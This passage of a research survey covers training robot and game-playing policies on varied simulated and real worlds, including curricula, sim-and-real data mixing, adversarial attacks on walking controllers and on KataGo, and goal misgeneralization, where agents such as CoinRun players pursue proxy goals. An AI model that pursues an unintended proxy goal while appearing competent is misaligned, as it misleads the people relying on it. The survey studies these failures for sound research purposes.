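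In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed that learning does stall in this way. Their refined objective requires a policy to keep worst-case regret as low as possible and also act well on the remaining levels. In their experiments, ReMiDi, an algorithm built on this idea, kept learning after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

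### Fourteen methods on five simulated robots

Most of these methods were shown to work on mazes and two-dimensional walkers. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 of them on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs per method on each robot. Eight numbers, including slope, step height and gap width, described each terrain. The table shows success rates for two of the robots, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on separate courses with stairs, slopes, trenches and other obstacles.

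| Training | Go1: random | Go1: courses | Barkour: random | Barkour: courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Uniform, easy terrain only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
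| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

"Harder after success" adapts Rudin and colleagues' terrain levels. It moves a group of robots to harder terrain when at least half of them succeed.

On random terrain, restricting uniform randomization to easy levels did about as well as the best adaptive methods. Some of ACCEL's earlier advantage may therefore have come from starting on easy levels. The test terrain was fairly easy, which favours training on easy levels, but policies trained uniformly on the full range weren't among the best even on full-difficulty terrain like that used in their training. Adaptation mattered more on the separate courses, where the success-based curriculum beat easy-only training by 7 points on Go1 and 14 on Barkour.

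Across five robots and four sets of test terrain, the success-based curriculum was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 13 of 20 comparisons. ACCEL was in 11, PAIRED in one, and Robust PLR and full-range uniform randomization in none. PAIRED also took nearly twice as much computing time, because it trains a second student. No method was best in every comparison. On the robot Spot, all 14 methods solved between 14% and 18% of the quarter-difficulty terrain, and a PAIRED variant that led there failed almost completely on another robot, Go2.

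These results support choosing worlds for the learner, but they give little reason to prefer estimated regret to a plain success rate. The same is true of the evidence from real robots. Lee and colleagues chose ANYmal's terrain with a rule close to learnability, and their policies worked on real robots, as did those from Rudin and colleagues' curriculum. The experiments with PAIRED, ACCEL and SFL described here were all in simulation. Rutherford and colleagues expect their navigation policies to transfer because other researchers moved a similar policy from an equally simple simulator to real robots, but they did not test this themselves.

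## Can varied real-world data replace varied simulation?

Every method of choosing simulated training worlds requires engineers to build a simulator that can produce them. An alternative that avoids this work is to train the policy by imitation on real-world data. People demonstrate a task in many real places with many real objects, and training makes the policy more likely to take the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. The physics and images are correct because they are real, but someone has to go to every new place and record there.

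### 32 places, 32 objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much of this variety a policy needs. The team recorded people using a hand-held gripper, which avoided moving a robot between environments, and trained a separate policy for each task. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. Another was to place a computer mouse on its pad. The team collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each, and trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs. Testers then scored each step of the task in eight new environments with new objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

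The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. The mouse policy scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. These figures imply an exponent of about −0.5, so halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many pairs.

That prediction extrapolates 37 times beyond the data. The curve is fitted to only six points, which the team judged too few to estimate a term for errors that more places can't remove, so it leaves that term out. If such errors exist, 1,191 pairs won't be enough.

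Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, but adding environments improved them even when the total number of demonstrations stayed fixed. With 32 pairs, policies for four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging chargers, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new environments. Four people collected the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon.

### A hundred homes

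Each of those policies performs only one task. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tried the same approach with a general-purpose model. It trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct samples for each version. It then tested the robots on household chores, such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, in mock homes that were not in the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

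But 104 locations were not enough by themselves. The model had also trained on recordings of stationary arms in many other homes and of various robots in laboratories. A model trained only on the mobile-robot data performed much worse, even when it had trained in the test homes. The full model, which also trained on images and text from the web, did similar chores in three real homes it had never encountered.

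*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same company, tested the variety of tasks instead of homes. The team trained one model without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first model did much worse on short tasks for which they had collected no data. Both models lost the same amount of data, so variety is the likely reason, unless the varied fifth also contained the tasks most similar to the test. The model trained on all the data often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar ones with an unfamiliar robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with such a large dataset, it is hard to be sure that any task is new.

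Demonstrations of mixed quality can make a policy worse. Ai and colleagues found that adding slower and clumsier demonstrations of folding laundry could lower performance. Performance rose when they labelled each demonstration with its speed and quality, which let them request fast, careful folding from the trained model.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Engineers can also train on both kinds of data. If α is the share of simulated samples, training minimizes

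$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}},$$

where each term is the average imitation error on one dataset. With α = 0.9, a batch of 100 samples contains about 90 simulated ones, however large the two datasets are.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied α, the simulated share of the training data, for a humanoid that had to move a cup, using 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. Success was highest, at 95%, when α was 99%. It was lower with an even split and fell to as little as 60% when α was 99.5% or more. Pooling the demonstrations without reweighting would have made about 98% of them simulated, so the best setting was close to no reweighting.

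The benefit of adding simulated data depends on how much real data is already available. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target position, and tested each policy 20 times. The table shows their best mixture for each amount of real data, along with the six-task average from Maddukuri and colleagues.

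| Task | Real demonstrations | Real data only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 10 | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing a block | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| Pushing a block | 150 | 100% | No gain |
| Six tasks, two robots | 20 or 50 per task | 45% | 83% |

Picking the best of several mixtures slightly inflates the block results, but every mixture beat real data alone with 10 or 50 real demonstrations. The average gain across the six tasks was 38 points, but it falls to 27 without the task of closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Simulated data also helped with object positions missing from the real demonstrations, raising success from 43% to 100% on the humanoid and from 11% to 28% on an arm.

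Adding simulated data helps only up to a point. When Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second simulator in place of reality, the gains levelled off, and only more data from that simulator improved performance further. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports gains from increasing the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations from 1:1 to 5:1. One type of policy improved from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. Another type never succeeded at either task with any mixture. The *RoboMIND* team attributes this to the difficulty of contact, but the first policy improved on the same tasks, so the second policy's design must be at least part of the problem.

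*HyperSim* (2026) gives a common explanation for why mixing simulated and real data works: the policy learns features that the two share. Results from Wei and colleagues complicate this explanation, because their best policies had learned to distinguish simulated images from real ones. Making the simulated images match the real ones perfectly lowered performance, and labelling each sample with its source raised it. The physics differed between simulation and reality, so the policy had to distinguish them to choose the right push. Domain randomization instead tries to make reality look like one more simulated variation.

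### Scanning a room and rebuilding it

A third approach starts with a real place but collects the demonstrations in simulation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid:

1. Photograph the room with a phone, with checkerboards in view to fix the scale.
2. Build two aligned models from the photographs. Gaussian splatting provides the images, and an AI agent constructs solid objects with masses, friction and working hinges.
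3. Have a person steer the simulated robot through each task 15 times.
4. Move the objects and the robot's starting point at random, adapt the recorded movements to fit, and run them in the simulator. Keep only the successes, which are a quarter to a third of attempts.
5. Train a vision-language-action model on the successes, and put it on the real robot.

Reconstructing the room and seven objects took about seven hours and cost $23. In step 4, if the robot stops slightly off course, the program moves the furniture by the same amount and tries again, so the attempt becomes a valid demonstration in a slightly different room. In a test on one task, leaving out this correction lowered the success rate from 61% to 16%.

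The three tasks were putting a banana in a basket, moving a hat from near the floor to the top of a cabinet, and closing a cabinet door with a foot before carrying a fruit basket to a stool. The table shows average success in 60 real trials.

| Training data per task | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 47% |
| 100 simulated | 43% |
| 800 simulated | 67% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 53% |

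One simulated demonstration was about as useful as one real one, and the simulator could produce many more. But the comparison leaves out time. By the team's figures, generating 800 simulated demonstrations took between 9 and 19 hours per task on eight graphics processors. An operator could have recorded more than 300 real ones in that time, and nobody tested how well those would have worked. The generation time matters less for a laboratory with spare computers and few operators.

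Yang and colleagues also tested the policies with objects and starting positions outside the range of the real demonstrations. Policies trained on simulated data succeeded in 69% of these trials, compared with 23% for those trained on real data. Only the simulated data included those arrangements, so the result shows how easily a simulator can cover more cases, not that its data are better.

Adding real data to the 800 simulated demonstrations seemed to make the policy worse, although the drop from 40 successes to 32 could be chance. A smaller experiment suggests that the images were the problem. A policy trained on a mixture of real and simulated data picked up a banana from one part of a table in 2 of 5 attempts. The team then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with ones from the real camera. The new policy succeeded in all 5 attempts, so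 the simulated movements were evidently good enough.

World Labs, which has acquired the simulation company SceniX, is developing a commercial version of this loop. The company states in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that its robots learned complex tasks with no real training data. However, its engine starts from recordings of the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task, so the process as a whole still needs real data.

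### Imitation, then reinforcement, in 150,000 scenes

Generated scenes don't have to copy any real place. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to walk up to a bowl and pick it up in about 150,000 different simulated interiors. A scripted controller with exact knowledge of each scene produced 650 hours of demonstrations in about 40 hours on one graphics processor. By comparison, the mobile-robot part of π0.5's training data was about 400 hours, all recorded in real homes.

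The success rate of imitation on new simulated scenes rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but was still 67% with 150,000. The script switched from walking to grasping according to an internal counter that the policy could not observe, which is another case of the imitation gap. The policy often reached for the bowl from too far away.

Reinforcement learning then raised success to 83%. The simulator started eight attempts from exactly the same state, and the program scored each attempt 1 or 0 and compared it with its group:

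$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If six of eight attempts from the same state succeed, each success gets a score of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so training mostly discourages what the robot did in the two failures. A real robot can't return to exactly the same state eight times. On the real G1, successes rose from 17 to 22 out of 30 trials. That difference could be due to chance, although it is consistent with the simulated result.

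The plateau doesn't show that imitation in general stops at 67%. The policy had no memory, and Rayyan and colleagues acknowledge that even a short history would probably have revealed some of what the script was doing. The script also used a hidden counter, which human demonstrators don't have.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COWBOY*, trained a wheeled robot with a four-fingered hand to pick up objects. When they used reinforcement learning for the whole task, the robot succeeded 96% of the time without obstacles but never in furnished scenes. They therefore used it only for the grasp, left the approach to a conventional controller, and trained one policy to imitate the combination in 8,192 simulated scenes with 250 objects. With no real training data, the robot lifted objects in 91% of attempts across 24 real scenes, some of them unlike any simulated type. Realistic sensing was essential.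 A policy trained on complete 3D shapes, instead of the partial view a depth camera gets, scored 94% in simulation and zero on the robot.

### Where should reinforcement learning happen?

Kyle Vedder, who worked on π0.7, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot models will follow language models, first imitating large datasets and then improving by reinforcement learning. He expects the reinforcement learning to happen in conventional simulators that reconstruct real scenes. His reason is that imitation leaves robots unreliable, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Much of the argument is an analogy, but the bowl-fetching results support it, as does Jin and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning in a simulator improved a vision-language-action model after imitation.

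Reinforcement learning can also be done outside a simulator. Physical Intelligence announced a method for reinforcement learning on real-world tasks in November 2025, and another in March 2026 that needs only a few hours of data for precise work. Ai and colleagues included attempts by the earlier specialist models in π0.7's training, and the general model matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

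The argument for real data is strongest for deformable objects and liquids, which Maddukuri and colleagues say remain hard to simulate accurately. World Labs admits that simple models can't fully capture how cables and packaging deform. Rayyan and colleagues say that contact with objects is harder to model than walking. Residual models can correct only some of these simulation errors.

The evidence for real data and the evidence for simulation come from largely different tasks. Robots trained on real data have folded clothes, peeled vegetables and poured water, while the simulation results are mostly about walking, grasping, carrying and pushing. Even tasks that sound alike can differ. The pouring task of Maddukuri and colleagues, for example, used a ping-pong ball instead of water. The wheeled robot did lift soft toys, but lifting a toy doesn't require predicting how it will fold. None of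 these experiments compared a policy trained on simulated cloth with one trained on real cloth, using the same laundry.

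## Why do policies trained on varied worlds still break?

A robot model that has mastered a task can fail at it after someone moves a camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models, including π0.5, on the same tasks while changing only the simulated robot's hardware and set-up, such as the position of its cameras or the strength of its motors' response. The eight models that completed all the tests succeeded in 93.2% of episodes on the standard robot, 76.7% with moderate changes and 50.9% with the largest ones. These are failures of competence, in which the robot can no longer do the task.

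### Conditions outside the training range

The simplest cause is a condition that training never included. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, could hardly turn a rolling sphere after training with a block. A world with zero probability in training adds nothing to the average score, so training never corrects the policy's behaviour there.

Extra variety may therefore help only with the kinds of change it includes. One of the nine models, OFT-Plus, has the same design as another, OpenVLA-OFT, but was trained further on disturbances that included changes in camera angle. The table shows their success rates, averaged over five levels of severity, with a third model for comparison.

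| Change to the robot | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Main camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Main camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
| Movements rotated by poor calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |
| Commands sent at the wrong rate | 66.1% | 65.3% | 55.7% |

The further training on varied images helped with the camera but not with faults that leave the image unchanged. X-VLA coped with poor calibration, apparently because it outputs the position the hand should reach, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs a small movement from the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting its error, whereas errors in a series of small movements can add up.

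Scores under standard conditions predict these differences poorly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best standard score fell to 73.9% under disturbances, while the most robust model scored 85.3%, even though several others beat it on the standard tests.

Combinations of changes are harder to cover. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran six policies from 400 starting situations with six changes, first one at a time and then all together. From some starting situations, a policy succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination, and from others it did the reverse. In the most affected case, these two groups made up 34.5% of the starting situations. For one policy under mild changes, 75% of the failures under the combination came from situations where it had succeeded under each change alone. Part of this may be chance, because if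 a policy succeeds under each change alone in most situations, even random failures will mostly fall in those situations. Still, a robot that passes a separate test for each change may fail when several occur at once.

### What randomized networks learn

A condition can also be unfamiliar even when it seems to fall within the training range. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained two simulated robot arms to reach a target, with and without random colours and textures on everything except the target. One of the arms, trained with randomisation and using camera images alone, did worse on the simulator's plain default colours than on random ones. Dai and colleagues had expected the plain scene to be an easy special case, and they suspect a form of overfitting to the random images. A likely reason is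 that random draws almost never make every surface plain at once.

The randomized networks' internal activity also overlapped more across differently altered scenes, which suggests that they had learned to ignore much of the change in appearance. These networks relied more on their LSTM memory, even though the physics never varied, and their image filters had larger weights or clearer spatial patterns. But the differences varied with the arm and with whether the policy also received joint readings, so engineers can't yet inspect a network for one clear sign of robustness.

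### An error that every simulated world shares

Randomizing a simulator's parameters changes the numbers in its equations, not the equations themselves. If the equations omit a physical effect, every simulated world omits it, however widely the parameters vary.

Hsieh and colleagues also trained a robot hand to turn a nut in a simulator without screw threads. The simulated nut stayed at the same height as it turned, and randomizing its mass, size and friction couldn't make it travel down a bolt. The policy could turn a real nut but couldn't drive it down, because the arm didn't move down with it. Simulated people can cause a similar problem. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they typically follow predefined movements and react in simple ways, which a policy may learn to exploit.

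One response is to train in several simulators at once, since each calculates contacts and motor forces differently. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 motions in up to three simulators, then tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo. It left out parameter randomization to isolate the effect of the simulators.

| Trained in | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
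| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The paper's main claim is that training in all three simulators gave an improvement of 52.8 percentage points over training in the worst single one. The improvement over IsaacGym alone was 6.4 points, and training with all three took more than twice as long per iteration. Combining simulators helped more when policies were tested in IsaacGym without having trained there. Their success rate in IsaacGym was 4.3% after training in Genesis, 14.3% after IsaacSim and 40.0% after both.

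Lei and colleagues also compared training in several simulators with parameter randomization, using a single motion. Policies trained in one randomized simulator succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in two simulators without randomization. The policy trained in three always succeeded. Policies trained in several simulators with parameter randomization worked on a real G1 without further training, but Lei and colleagues give no success rates for these tests and no comparison with a single simulator.

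They also prove that a mixture of simulators can have a smaller gap than the best single one if some mixture is closer to the real physics than any single simulator. A mixture is closer only if the simulators make their worst errors in different situations, for example if one is accurate about landing and the other about sliding. If a real foot slides 2 centimetres, and one simulator predicts 1 while another predicts 3, picking one of them at random gives an error of 1 centimetre every time, the same as using either alone. A better argument for the method may be that a policy that can handle slides of both 1 and 3 centimetres will probably handle 2. Neither argument applies to an error that all the simulators share, such as treating a flexible leg as rigid.

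### Worlds too rare to affect the average

Even when the real world is among the training worlds, the policy may do badly there because the world is rare. Suppose one training world in a hundred has an icy floor. A careful policy scores 90 in every world. A bold policy walks slightly faster and scores 91 in the other 99 worlds, but falls on ice and scores 0. Its average is

$$0.99\times 91+0.01\times 0=90.09.$$

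Randomized training therefore prefers the bold policy, which gives up 90 points on ice to gain one point elsewhere. In general, training sacrifices a world of probability p whenever

$$p\,L<(1-p)\,g,$$

where L is the loss in that world and g is the gain in all the others. With p = 0.01, a gain of one point outweighs any loss below 99. If the robot then works in a place where one floor in ten is icy, the bold policy averages 81.9 and the careful one still averages 90.

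Drawing the icy world 1.2% of the time would be enough to reverse the choice, but engineers would have to know that ice was the problem. They may not learn this from random testing, since ten trials have a 90% chance of including no ice.

A policy that recognizes ice in time can slow down on it and still walk fast on other floors. A policy is likely to sacrifice performance on ice for speed elsewhere when the first sign of ice is a fall, or when training is too short for it to learn a separate response to something so rare. Average scores can hide this weakness, as they did in Rutherford and colleagues' robot navigation tests.

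### Pushes chosen to make a robot fall

Some failures are so rare under random variation that only a deliberate search finds them. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make a simulated ANYmal robot fall. They first ran four standard tests of a simple walking controller, with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. Under the same force limit, the adversary made the robot fall every time.

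That controller had trained without random pushes, so the team trained another with pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller without this training, but an adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall. Each push was within the training range, but training was unlikely to produce that sequence of pushes. Suppose a robot falls only after one specific sequence of ten pushes, each in one of eight directions. Random pushes would produce it about once in a billion attempts. An adversary can find that sequence much faster, because it observes how the robot reacts and learns which pushes bring it closer to falling.

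Shi and colleagues then attacked Miki and colleagues' controller, which had taken ANYmal up a Swiss mountain without a fall. Small errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation, combined with badly timed steering commands, destabilized it on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real robot. The errors stayed within 3 degrees, and the real robot had shown errors almost that large while walking indoors. Within the limits the team set, any two kinds of disturbance together could destabilize the robot, but no single kind could. This agrees with Sawada and Kasahara's finding that separate tests can miss failures.

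The failures the adversary found also depended on its reward. When Shi and colleagues gave it the negative of the robot's reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done in 2017, it did not make the robot fall. Instead, it made the robot track its commanded speed poorly, because that reduced the robot's reward more than a fall did.

People found few of these weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to make the simple controller fall, and three succeeded. Longer practice might have raised that number, but the result suggests engineers who test a robot by pushing it by hand will miss most such failures.

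Training against the adversary helped considerably. The team trained Miki's controller further, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. New adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. But this defence can be narrow. After the simple controller was trained against pushes from only one side, a new adversary defeated it by pushing mostly from the other.

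### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An agent that learns a game by playing against itself constantly meets new positions and an improving opponent, but the policy it learns can still have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. KataGo, a Go program trained mainly in this way, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary itself plays badly enough to lose to amateurs.

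The adversary wins because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat other strong programs.

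Self-play doesn't guarantee that training includes such positions. Both players judge the board the same way, so neither is likely to steer toward a position that both misjudge. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. They tested whether three defences could remove it by training new attackers against each defended program. The first row of the table is an earlier result from Wang and colleagues.

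| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to self-play, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More training of this kind, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. KataGo's developers stopped the original attacker almost completely by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers. Another new attacker, trained with under 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining transformer layers with a more conventional design significantly reduced an attacker's average success rate, which had been 70.4%.

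Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training on enough different attacks might produce a fully robust program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Most of the effective new attacks still used rings. People could easily handle these variations, but the program's defences didn't carry over from one to the next.

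### Sampled and chosen variation

Random trials estimate how often a policy fails when chance picks the conditions. An adversary searches for any condition in which it fails. For a distribution p over a set of worlds Ξ, the two quantities are

$$P_{\xi\sim p}\big(\pi\text{ fails in }\xi\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\,P\big(\pi\text{ fails in }\xi\big).$$

Here ξ includes the whole sequence of disturbances in an episode. The first quantity can be close to 0 while the second is 1. If a robot never falls in 1,000 random trials, we can be 95% confident that it falls in fewer than 0.3% of such trials. Shi and colleagues' simple controller met that standard, but the adversary still made it fall every time.

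Whether a policy's failure rate or its worst case matters more depends on whether an opponent picks the conditions. A low failure rate may be good enough for a robot walking on a mountain, as long as the trials resemble the mountain, because wind and gravel aren't chosen to exploit the robot's weaknesses. An opponent can repeat whatever works, so a policy can lose almost every game because of a weakness that would very rarely show up by chance. Adversarial tests are still useful without an opponent because they reveal failures that engineers can fix, but they don't measure how often those failures would occur by chance.

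More random trials give a more precise estimate of the first quantity. The second is harder to establish, since a poorly trained attacker may fail where a better one would succeed. During Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three versions of the Go program held up well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat all three. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The adversaries that failed against Shi and colleagues' improved walking controller may also have got stuck.

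## When does variety fail to teach the intended goal?

An agent can keep all its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This differs from the failure of a robot that falls on ice, which fails at the task it was trying to do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, the game in which agents trained on 16,000 random levels played new ones almost perfectly.

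### Many levels, one place for the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels. The layouts, obstacles and enemies differed, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often accidental collection happens, collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also made the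 coin invisible. Their agent's reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had almost no influence on where the agent went.

Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels largely fixed this. When Langosco's team did so in 2% of levels, agents went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents also collected it when it was placed elsewhere.

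### Why more levels of the same kind cannot help

Let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that goes to the coin and $\pi_{\text{end}}$ one that goes to the end of the level. In every training level ξ, both reach the same spot by the same route, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}},\xi)=J(\pi_{\text{end}},\xi)\quad\text{for every }\xi\text{ with }p(\xi)>0.$$

If a policy that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues a proxy goal (an unintended goal that happens to fit) earn the same reward in every training level, their average scores are equal, however many levels there are and however training weights them. Their worst scores and regrets are also equal, so choosing levels more cleverly from the same set doesn't help. Training can favour the intended goal only if it includes a separating level, in which the two policies earn different rewards.

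The value network has the same problem. Suppose it scores a scene as

$$\hat V=w_{\text{coin}}\,c+w_{\text{end}}\,e,$$

where c is 1 if the coin is in view and e is 1 if the end wall is, and both are otherwise 0. In training, c always equals e, so only the sum of the weights matters. If the right prediction is 10 points, the weights (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all fit perfectly. The design of the network and the training algorithm decide which of them the agent learns.

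Langosco's team measured the real network's value predictions on 950 images. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, which corresponds to weights near (0, 10). When the team made the end wall passable, the predicted value was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned a different proxy from the value function, and its behaviour fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

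Ordinary variety can make the consequences worse. An agent trained on 100,000 levels reliably gets to the wrong place, while one trained on 100 would often die on the way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, a better model reduces incompetent behaviour. But if the agent's idea of what is rewarding is wrong, the better model also makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

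### Corners, colours and keys

In a second experiment, Langosco's team trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The team also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and they kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape.

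In the third game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and they needed a key to open each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what they were carrying.

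Shah's team collected further examples, including one with a language model, Gopher.

| Intended goal | Training situation | Test situation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps, with the monsters often all destroyed | The agent kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples |
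| Cut trees sustainably | The agent is still too clumsy to cut many | The same agent after it has improved | It cut down nearly every tree and took a long time to learn restraint |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner shows the right order | The partner takes a wrong order | The agent followed its partner and scored worse than random movement |
| Work out a sum, asking for any unknown values | Ten worked examples, each with two unknowns | A sum with no unknowns | Gopher asked for the value of a plain number before answering |

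In the tree example, the agent's own progress created the new situation, without anyone changing the environment. The agent in the sphere example received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected its mistake.

Experiments after Gopher (2021) that trained language models in many environments, such as *RLVE* and *AgentRobustBench*, counted correct answers and calls. Those scores don't show whether a model learned the intended goal or one that only matched it during training.

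Unlike in CoinRun, the two goals in the monster game were not exactly tied, because apples earned reward and shields never did. In short episodes, though, this difference was too small to matter during training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved as intended.

### What a few separating levels are worth

Suppose an agent that pursues the coin gets it in 98% of all levels. An agent that runs to the end also gets it in 98% of ordinary levels, but in only 55% of separating levels, by accident. These figures are close to the measured ones. If a share p of the training levels are separating, the proxy goal costs

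$$p\,(0.98-0.55)=0.43\,p$$

in average success.

| Share of separating levels | Coin agent | End-of-level agent | Cost of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 97.96% | 0.04 points |
| 2% | 98% | 97.14% | 0.86 points |
| 10% | 98% | 93.7% | 4.3 points |
| 100% | 98% | 55% | 43 points |

When only 0.1% of training levels are separating, training has little to correct. If each update uses 256 random levels, about three updates in four include no separating level. Training that stops within a tenth of a point of the best average could produce either agent. In the test, where every level is separating, the same mistake lowers the average by 43 points.

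An agent that learns the wrong goal may even have the higher average score. Suppose that ignoring the coin makes the task easier to learn, so that the end-of-level agent scores half a percentage point higher on ordinary levels. Its average is then higher whenever 0.43p < 0.005(1−p), or when p is below about 1.1%. A policy makes the same trade when it gives up performance on a rare icy floor for a little extra speed elsewhere.

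Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If scores range from 0 to 1 and p is at most ε, at least one policy with an average score within ε of the best fully pursues the proxy goal. Training that guarantees only a score within ε of the best could therefore find such a policy, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was mostly enough to teach the intended goal, although by the calculation above, pursuing the proxy lowered the score by less than one point.

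### Searching for the levels where the proxy fails

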